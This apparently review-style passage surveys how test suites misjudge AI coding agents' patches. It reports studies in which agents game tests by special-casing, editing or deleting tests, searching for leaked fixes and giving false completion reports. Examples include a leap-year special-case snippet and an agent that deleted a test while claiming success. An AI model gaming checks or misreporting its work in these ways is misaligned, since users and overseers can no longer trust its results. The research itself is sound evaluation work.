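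Zhang and colleagues used a stricter standard of evidence on a different collection, SWE-Gym. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it wrong and a script showed that it changed behaviour that the developers' fix left unchanged. By this rule, 26 per cent of the 1,854 passing patches from a small model were wrong, and another 37 per cent were undetermined. Even this evidence is not conclusive. When two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one agreed with the verdict on 10 and the other on 12.

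Other estimates are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early agent based on GPT-4, for which 12.75 per cent of 251 patches were wrong but passed the tests, and a comparison of three systems in which 7.8 per cent of passing patches were wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, do not pool such figures because some are shares of all patches and others are shares of passing ones. The rates also depend on how often each agent makes mistakes.

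### What maintainers thought of passing patches

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches and decided whether they would merge each one. The maintainers work on three of the SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). Five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 wrote the patches, and METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each one.

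Whether to accept a patch is partly a matter of taste, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted scores 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, a model's benchmark score was 24 percentage points higher than its adjusted acceptance rate.

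Maintainers who rejected a patch could say that it did not fix the problem, that it broke other code, or that its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons indicate a false pass, because the tests aren't meant to judge style. The figure of one half includes rejections for all three reasons, so it can't be used as a false-pass rate.

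Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the main change was that patches that would have failed the tests now had poor quality as their only fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

The agents had one attempt each and could not respond to a reviewer's comments, whereas a human developer normally would. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already in their projects, and that would have made the standard too high. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR notes that later models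 might do better or worse.

### Contest tests written by experts

Tests should be most reliable where the task is stated exactly, as in programming contests. The problem statement defines the right output for every allowed input, and a contestant's program is accepted if it passes a hidden test suite written by the organisers. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, examined 20,375 accepted programs by human contestants on the contest site AtCoder.

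Their audit worked as follows:

1. A coding agent read a problem statement and one accepted solution, and wrote up to 50 difficult inputs. It could not see the official tests or the programs under audit.
2. The researchers ran the accepted programs on these inputs and compared each output with the consensus of eight accepted solutions.
3. A separate checker, which another model run had written from the statement alone, discarded any input that the statement did not allow.
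4. Where the consensus was in doubt, a vote among up to 200 accepted programs, or a slow but simple solution that tries every possibility, settled the matter.

With Codex as the agent, 729 accepted programs failed repeatedly. In the wider vote, 125 of these were judged correct because the eight solutions had been wrong, and 123 of the 125 came from a single problem. Another 15 differed only by rounding. That left 589 buggy programs, or 2.9 per cent of the sample, spread over 74 of the 106 problems. Most gave a wrong answer, and 44 crashed.

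Four other agents followed the same procedure, and together the five found 906 buggy programs, or 4.4 per cent. This is a lower bound for the sample. Codex missed 317 of the 906, so a sixth agent might well find more. The researchers also dropped 1,094 programs that had failed only on forbidden inputs, without looking for an allowed input that would expose them, and they did not count slowness as a bug. A mistake shared by most accepted solutions would also go undetected. The sample consisted of the first 200 accepted programs for each problem, so the percentage may not hold for the whole site.

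The official suites are still good. Among programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 1,136 that Codex's tests missed. Several things could explain the much higher share of false passes on SWE-bench. An issue describes the task less precisely than a contest problem does, and a pull request often comes with only a few new tests. The programmers may also have made mistakes at different rates.

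### Tests that demand more than the task states

In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any issues they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of these problems.

In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning they accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One example comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue was a request for pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers had declared for their variables. The developers' fix included a new function called get_annotation, which is not named in the issue, and their tests load this function by name. An agent that solves the problem without a function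 of that name fails, because the test file stops with an error before checking anything.

In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for something the agent had not been asked to do. One task involves a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, that finds the roots of equations in modular arithmetic. The task describes one fault, a missing root at zero, but the original pull request fixed three issues and its tests cover all three. Models often repaired the fault in the description and then failed the tests for the other two.

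The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI published its audit of that benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Coding agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent of the public tasks). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

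"Broken" here covers both tests that reject correct code and tests that accept wrong code, so the 30 per cent is not a rate of false rejections. Tests that checked too little of the requested feature, and so could accept incomplete code, were the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1 per cent according to the agents.

### Why an audit of failures gives no overall rate

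OpenAI's figure of 59.4 per cent covers only problems that a strong model often failed. Tests that reject right solutions cause failures, so they are more common among these problems than in the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems out of 138 and did not examine the other 362. If those were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16 per cent.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether each task's tests would reject some reasonable and correct solution, and flagged the task if both answered yes. On tasks with a known answer, this method flagged 89 per cent of the unfair ones and 4 per cent of the fair ones, though these were clear cases. It flagged 23 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 per cent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

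The flagged share depended strongly on how many of the 30 leading systems solved a task:

| Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | Share flagged as unfair |
|---|---|
| No leading system solves it | 85% |
| At least 90% of leading systems solve it | 5% |
| All 500 tasks | 23% |

Auditing only unsolved tasks would overestimate the rate nearly fourfold. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in SWE-Gym using a different method, which counted a task only if its tests rejected an actual alternative solution. In a sample of SWE-Gym tasks, this was true of 74 per cent of the tasks their small model never solved, compared with 20 per cent of the tasks it sometimes solved.

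Auditing failures also hides false passes. A weak test makes a task easier, so the task is less likely to be among the failures.

### What happened to late-2026 agents when the tasks were repaired

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that engineers at Scale AI and Reflection AI reviewed SWE-bench Pro and repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. When a test required something reasonable that the instructions had left out, the engineers added it to the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the solution, then had to solve the new version. When the test itself was the problem, they usually removed the task. They did not rewrite tests to match the instructions.

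| Fault | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | Rejects right code |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Rejects right code |
| The grading software or its environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | Rejects right code |
| The tests check too little, or incidental details | 1 | 33 | Accepts incomplete code |
| The instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Makes the task easier |
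| Other | 15 | 6 | |

In one task, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. If it could not read an application's name, it had to use the name of the application's folder. Agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the developers' code strips the ending. No system had solved the task. After the engineers added a sentence about the ending, all five systems they tried solved it.

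On the 642 remaining tasks, eleven systems from late 2026 scored between 87.2 and 99.4 per cent. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, failed four. Before the repairs, OpenAI had reported 80.3 per cent as the best score on the original tasks. Newer models, the removal of 89 tasks and the repairs all contributed to the rise.

However, high scores after the repairs are weak evidence about false passes, because the engineers wrote almost no new tests. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of the original Pro tasks, the average system's score fell by 16 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

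Weak agents usually fail through their own mistakes, so false rejections make up a larger share of failures as agents improve. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. Those patches came from models released up to September 2025, and METR did not choose them at random.

### Repairing one error can cause the other

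A stricter test catches more wrong patches but may also reject right ones, as in the 53 tasks that Yu and colleagues had to correct. When Aggarwal and Hu made tests looser, the tests accepted wrong patches.

Aggarwal and Hu took 2,186 patches by leading systems that had failed the tests for the new behaviour on flagged tasks but had not broken any regression test. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen any test requirement that the issue did not justify. For example, one issue reported that Django crashed when a user entered an absurdly large year. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions, so a patch that stops the crash and returns the user's own input fails. With the loosened tests, 61 per cent of the patches passed.

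Some of these patches were probably wrong, since looser tests also accept more wrong patches. To estimate how many, the researchers made the model loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the 417 patches that the original tests had rejected on those tasks, 29 per cent passed the looser tests. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed check had covered. The researchers therefore treat the 61 per cent as an upper bound on the share of patches that overly strict tests had wrongly rejected.

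Accepting wrong code raises a benchmark score and rejecting right code lowers it, so the two kinds of error partly cancel. Stronger tests lowered the scores of 30 leading systems by an average of 14.6 points. Accepting every patch that passed the looser tests would raise the scores of 30 leading systems by a median of 9 points. A system's overall score may therefore be more accurate than the test results on individual tasks, but this doesn't help someone deciding whether to use a particular patch.

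### What each error does to an agent that stops on a pass

In these benchmarks the agent never sees the tests, so a wrong verdict affects its score but not its work. When the same kind of suite is the completion signal, the agent sees a failure and responds to it. What it does next depends on the error:

| Error | Example | Likely response | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pass | Only a text password tested | The agent stops | Faulty code and a report that the tests pass |
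| False rejection over an unstated detail | The function must be called get_annotation | The agent reads the error and adds the name | Working code, after some extra effort |
| False rejection over an unrequested feature | Three issues tested, one described | The agent builds the rest, or runs out of time | More changes than requested, or an unfinished task |
| False rejection over a wrong expected answer | A test that treats 1900 as a leap year | The agent replaces right code with wrong code | Faulty code and a report that the tests pass |

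When tests accept wrong code, the agent has no reason to keep working and the user has no reason to check the code. When tests reject right code, the failure can draw attention to the mistake because the agent has to deal with it. But the agent can then end up with wrong code that passes, either because the test is wrong, as in the last row, or because each extra attempt is another chance for wrong code to pass.

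Suppose 90 per cent of an agent's independent attempts at a task are right, and the test suite accepts one wrong attempt in ten. If the suite accepts every right attempt, 91 per cent of attempts pass, and about one pass in 90 is wrong. Now suppose the suite accepts only one right attempt in ten, because the others do not match some unstated detail. Then 10 per cent of attempts pass, made up of 9 per cent that are right and 1 per cent that are wrong. The agent needs ten attempts on average to get a pass, instead of about one, and one pass in ten is wrong, although the suite still accepts the same share of wrong attempts.

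## How often do agents pass tests without doing the task?

An agent whose code keeps failing a test can sometimes get a pass without solving the task. Agents seldom do this when the tests are fair and the problem is short. When no correct program can pass, some models do it more than half the time. Researchers use "reward hacking" or "cheating" for several behaviours:

- Special-casing, as in the leap-year program that only looked up the tested years.
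- Test tampering, in which the agent deletes a failing test, skips it or changes what it expects.
- Finding a leaked answer, for example in a later version of the project. The resulting code may be right, but the agent did not work it out.
- False reporting, in which the agent tells the user that it has finished or checked something when it has not.

Special-casing can be as small as two lines in an otherwise reasonable function:

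```
def is_leap(year):
    if year == 1900:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

This function passes tests for 2023, 2024, 2000 and 1900, but it gets 1800 and 2100 wrong. An agent might add the two lines to make a failing test pass, or because it wrongly treats 1900 as the only exception, and the code would look the same in both cases. SpecBench's gap between visible and held-out scores is ambiguous in the same way, because honest mistakes also widen it. Researchers have tried several ways to distinguish gaming from honest mistakes.

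### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests for coding tasks so that an agent cannot pass them honestly. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and a language model altered the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer. For example, the altered test for a function that counts certain integers in a range requires 3 when the correct count is 2. In the "conflicting" version, an extra test contradicts an existing one. Each version has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench.

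The researchers instructed the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that followed these instructions would score zero, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent, OpenAI's o3 passed 49 per cent, and the average for all eight models was 38 per cent. Pass rates were much lower on contest problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off versions.

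The models also differed in method. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder passed mainly by editing the tests, which accounted for more than 79 per cent of their passes. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, including special-casing and code that returned different results for the same input.

Some of these passes did little harm. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the altered test contained a false assertion about copied objects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 corrected the test by reversing the assertion and explained why in a comment. This broke an explicit instruction, but a user might have been glad of the change. The ImpossibleBench rate therefore measures how often agents break the rules to pass, though the code they leave behind is not always wrong.

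### Instructions, access and a way out

Zhong and colleagues also tried four sets of instructions on the conflicting contest problems. Every set forbade changes to the tests. The loosest told the agent to implement the specification and pass all tests. The strictest told it to stop if it found a flawed test and not to adapt the code to fit. Between the loosest and the strictest, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 per cent to 1 per cent, and o3's from more than 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The instructions did not significantly affect scores on the ordinary problems.

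Instructions mattered less on the larger SWE-bench tasks. With looser wording, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting version rose only from 54 to 66 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50 to 55 per cent.

Hiding the tests brought the rate of passing without doing the task close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their ordinary scores and stopped the tampering. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had passed mainly by editing tests. It could not prevent special-casing, since an agent that can read a test can write code just to pass it.

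When the agents could submit several times and see which tests failed, their average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80 to 83 per cent, and their cheating rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 33 to 38 per cent. Letting the agents stop and ask for human help cut the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 54 to 9 per cent and that of its o3 from 49 to 12 per cent, but changed Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Some of the cheating therefore seems to come from setups in which an agent can only keep submitting.

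### Fair tests with some cases held back

Most real tasks have an honest solution, so *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026; first version November 2025) used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems without altering the tests. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder with the problem, a test script and the test cases, and could edit all of them. The researchers held back 30 per cent of the cases from the agents, up to ten per problem.

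To look for gaming, the researchers ran the held-out tests, checked whether the agent had changed the test files, and had language models read the submitted code. A person then reviewed the submissions that any of these checks flagged.

The table shows results for 145 problems, leaving out nine whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. A "heuristic" solution handles some cases properly and guesses the rest, for example by returning 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right.

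| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Special-cased the tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted a test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

The deletions came after Gemini's code had passed. Gabor and colleagues attribute them to a tendency to clean up and do not count them as reward hacking.

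For someone who relies on a pass, the share of passes that are not genuine matters more than the share of all attempts that are not. Claude Code passed the visible tests on 70 of the 145 problems. One of those passes came from special-casing and six from heuristics, so 10% were not genuine. Codex passed on 114 problems, and only one of those passes was not genuine. Most of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, and two of its three special-cased ones, failed the visible tests.

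Codex special-cased four of the nine faulty problems, Claude Code three and Gemini two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the increase is consistent with ImpossibleBench's results.

The held-out tests were an imperfect detector. Across all 154 problems, 14 submissions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacking and three were heuristics, but the other four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions also passed the held-out tests.

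Language models that read the code did better, and GPT-5 made only one mistake on the fair problems. Larger programs are harder to judge. In ImpossibleBench, similar judges caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on contest problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench tasks. One judge accepted an agent's claim that it had kept an outdated setting for "backward compatibility", although the task was to stop preferring that setting.

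### Looking for an answer that is not there

An agent can pass tests by copying the right answer, so passing is weak evidence that it did the task. If a benchmark's makers copy a project carelessly, the copy includes the project's later history, which contains the fix the agent is supposed to write. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) cites a report by Cursor, the code editor company, that one leading model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out in most of its successful solutions.

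Gui removed the leaks and tested whether agents still looked for them. The 20 tasks came from a private collection based on the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler toolkit LLVM. Each of the nine models tried each task three times. They could read the project but not change it, they had no internet access, and the project's history stopped before the fix. Gui counted attempts to find the answer, but not routine looks through the project's history or fixes that a model remembered from its training.

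Nearly every model made such attempts, mostly on the harder tasks and after honest work had stalled. On the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, the number with an attempt in at least one of the three runs was:

| Model | Tasks with an attempt, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 and M3.1 Flash | 9 each |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash | 6 each |
| GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and MiMo V2.6 Flash | 4 each |
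| Kimi K2.7 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had one hit across all 20 tasks. Like Kimi K2.7's, it came from a task to repair a build failure, the same one in both cases. Gui accepts that looking through the installed software was an ordinary part of that task.

Other hits may be innocent too. A programmer who fixes a bug in an old copy of FFmpeg might well check whether a newer version has already fixed it, and Gui counts an attempt to check online as a hit. Some runs are harder to explain this way. In one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the missing fix might still be in the copied project, then searched for it. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so the counts do not show how common it is on everyday work. The experiment left out OpenAI's GPT models because they were incompatible with its software.

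### What agents tell their users

Data from ordinary use is scarcer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 real sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the others from Transluce's own work. A language model, Claude Opus 5, read each session and compared the agent's statements to the user with the recorded commands and results.

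It marked a session as "overselling" if a user who read only the agent's messages would think the work was in a better state than the evidence supported, and if the agent could easily have given an accurate report. A case counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious.

In one severe case, a user asked an agent to convert a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. The agent could not convert one test and deleted it. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but in its summary to the user it wrote "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick.

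Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of 4,788 public sessions and 0.1 per cent of Transluce's own 3,627 sessions, or about 1 per cent overall. Its figure of around 2 per cent covers only the public sessions. Including milder cases, the rates were 34.7 per cent for the public sessions and 5.7 per cent for Transluce's own. In a milder case, an agent might list a menu link as "verified working" on a page it could not open.

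The study also counted sessions in which an agent weakened or bypassed a check without permission, for instance by loosening a test or skipping a required review. This happened in 14.7 per cent of the public sessions and was severe in 1.9 per cent. Almost half of the severe cases came from one user, whose sessions contained detailed review rules that agents could break. The rate partly reflects how users work, because an agent cannot bypass checks in a session that has none.

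Both measures cover more than tests, and the judge could miss a false report if nothing in the record contradicted it. But the figures show that an agent's claim that the tests pass is weaker evidence than the test output.

### How cheating changes a measurement

If agents cheat often enough, researchers can no longer measure what the agents can do. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

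| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Treating cheating attempts as failures makes sense if the model cheated because it could not do the task, but it understates the model's ability when it cheated on tasks it could have done. Treating them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. Based on other scores and the general trend, it believes the model is not far ahead of its competitors.

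In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how an evaluation's scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

### Why the rates are so far apart

The published rates for a single model, GPT-5, run from under 1 per cent to 92 per cent:

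| Situation | Share of attempts counted as gaming | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Contest problems with fair tests | 0.7% | Gabor and colleagues |
| Conflicting tests on contest problems, strictest instructions | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| METR's software and research tasks | 2.3% | METR, as cited by Gabor and colleagues |
| One wrong test on contest problems, strictest instructions | 2.9% | Zhong and colleagues |
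| Contest problems with faulty tests | 44% (4 of 9) | Gabor and colleagues |
| Conflicting tests on SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| One wrong test on SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions | 76% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Conflicting tests on contest problems, loose instructions | 92% | Zhong and colleagues |

The highest figures all come from tests that a correct program cannot reliably pass. Audits of SWE-bench found such tests outside these experiments too, though those usually demand an unstated detail rather than contradict the task. The kind of fault may matter, as Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to special-case a test when its expected answer is valid but arbitrary than when it is plainly wrong.

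The effect of difficulty on cheating seems to differ between studies. Gui saw few attempts to cheat on easy tasks, while in ImpossibleBench agents cheated more on the altered versions of easy tasks. One likely reason is that agents can solve easy tasks honestly when the tests allow it, but when the tests don't, easy tasks also take less work to understand and find a shortcut for. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, says he sees more misbehaviour than a typical user probably would, because he gives agents long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check.

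Much of the remaining difference comes from differing definitions of reward hacking. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 classified 4.5 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's programs as reward hacking, or 25.3 per cent if heuristic solutions are included.

### Do newer models do it less?

Evidence on whether newer models cheat less is mixed and differs by developer. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but OpenAI's models improved less, and stronger models generally cheated more. EvilGenie's later runs, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, show no significant trend overall but a decline in cheating among Anthropic's reasoning models. Gabor and colleagues warn that newer models solve more of a fixed set of problems, so cheating may have moved to harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 almost never cheated on Gui's tasks, which also suggests progress at Anthropic, while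 METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests the opposite at OpenAI.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that confirmed violations on five sets of agent tasks generally rose from one model release to the next, up to the releases of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Its figures depend on the loopholes in each task, so they describe these benchmarks better than they describe the models.

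*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, found that problems between developers and agents became less frequent over time, but agents' inaccurate reports about their own work increased. The analysis identified problems by looking for developers' objections, so it missed any false report that nobody noticed.

### Has the agent simply obeyed?

If a user asks an agent only to make the tests pass, and it deletes the failing test, it has done what the user said. Deleting the test could also satisfy a `/goal` condition that requires all tests to pass. On this view, the request is at fault, and "cheating" is the wrong word.

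The objection is reasonable for loosely worded requests. It does not explain ImpossibleBench's main results, because those agents were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong. The words "pass all tests" did not cause the high cheating rates on contest problems either, since GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when the researchers left those words out and asked only for an implementation of the specification. Seeing the tests and getting feedback on failures was apparently enough to make the agents aim for a pass. Gui thinks models learn such shortcuts in training, where passing tests earns a reward.

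Following instructions also doesn't excuse a false report. The agent that deleted an integration test could have met a literal reading of its task and still told the user what it had deleted, so that the user could decide whether the missing test mattered.

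## What does rewarding passed tests in training teach a model?

An agent that retries until the tests pass changes its code but not the underlying model. Developers also train models by rewarding attempts that pass tests. If an incorrect program passes, the reward makes the model more likely to write similar programs on other tasks.

### One round of training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in such rewards, describe a widely used method for code and mathematics. One round goes as follows:

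1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, for example eight.
2. A program runs the tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive score become more probable and attempts with a negative score less probable.

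If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each passing attempt scores 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each failing one scores about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, no attempt did better than another, so the model doesn't change.

Suppose the task is to write a leap-year function and the tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2000. One passing attempt follows the Gregorian rule and the other is a lookup table. Both score 1.73, so training reinforces both. If the suite also wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, the correct program scores below zero and a program that only checks divisibility by 4 scores above zero, so training pushes the model from the correct program towards the wrong one.

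*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that repeated rewards are enough for this to happen, even if the model never sees the tests.

How much the errors matter depends partly on how common they are. Let *w* again be the probability that a wrong attempt passes, and let *f* be the probability that a right attempt fails. On average a right attempt earns 1 − *f* and a wrong one earns *w*, so right attempts are ahead by

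1 − *f* − *w*.

With *w* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.3, the lead is 0.6 instead of 1. In Gupta and Joshi's theoretical analysis, the model learns at a speed proportional to this lead, learns nothing if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Experiments on code matched the analysis, except that false passes did more harm than false rejections at the same lead. With a lead of 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 when the verdicts were right.

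### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

That analysis assumes that the errors are random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found, by deliberately flipping test verdicts, that models can tolerate quite a lot of random error. According to Gupta and Joshi, the best result stayed within 2 points of training without errors when up to 15 per cent of verdicts were flipped for a whole group of attempts at once. But flipping 10 per cent for individual attempts lowered the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

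A real test suite makes consistent errors rather than random ones, accepting the same wrong program every time. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* notes that its controlled experiments do not model such errors. Egashira and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, built some into a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the share of correct answers fell from 85.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent. When the trigger was an opening "Certainly", the share stalled at 64.3 per cent. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the model gained too little from it.

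False rejections can also teach a model unintended behavior. In the same experiments, a model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a faulty checker depends less on how often it errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. An agent that can edit its tests can exploit such an error on every task. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could change both their solution and the test file, and some that could solve the problems honestly switched to easier exploits. Earlier training also made a difference. Six models first learned from examples of which 1.2 per cent contained such an exploit. Two of them began exploiting the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to exploit the tests, and their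 real performance stalled.

Ordinary gaps in a test suite may do less damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small model on 250 short Python tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. The version with the weak tests collected 8.37 points more reward in training. On new tasks, judged by the larger set of tests, it was only 0.20 points behind, and Zhang ruled out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95 per cent confidence.

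Zhang then checked all 2,821 attempts that had passed the weak tests and failed the extra ones. About 48 per cent were wrong. Some of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty. The rate of such passes did not grow during training, even when training ran for twice as long, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The mistakes also varied from task to task, so there was no single trick for the model to learn. The experiment used short tasks and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than those in commercial coding agents, so it cannot rule out more harm to larger models or from longer training.

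### Three measures of a check

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a June paper by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, proposes three measures of a check that supplies rewards:

- Scalability is whether the check is cheap enough to run as often as training requires.
- Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intention it captures.
- Robustness is whether its verdicts hold up on unusual work and against a model that training pushes to exploit it.

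A check used in training should be fast, faithful to what the user wants, and hard to exploit, but most checks do well on only two of these. Unit tests are fast and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Language models acting as judges are fast and cover more, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and hard to exploit, but too slow for training.

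The Qwen team tried to make its tests more faithful by removing bad tasks. A second agent reads the instructions, explores the project and the tests, and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. It is meant to catch problems such as instructions that refer to a private chat and tests that expect a spelling mistake in the output. The team compared the agent's decisions with human labels, using a score that combines precision and recall. In the setup that was best at judging tests, the agent scored about 91 per cent on clarity and 81 per cent on whether the tests matched the instructions, which is harder to judge because a mismatch can be subtle. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, but not on SWE-bench Verified.

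### What the agents did to pass

The team also had an automated reviewer read the agent's attempts at training tasks and mark behaviour that might be a shortcut to passing. On average, 59.99 per cent of all attempts passed.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
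| Writing the patch to suit the checker | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Changing the software that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Changing the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |

Before training, the team had removed later changes from each project's history and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. The team credits these steps for the low pass rates of several shortcuts, but retrieving a solution still worked.

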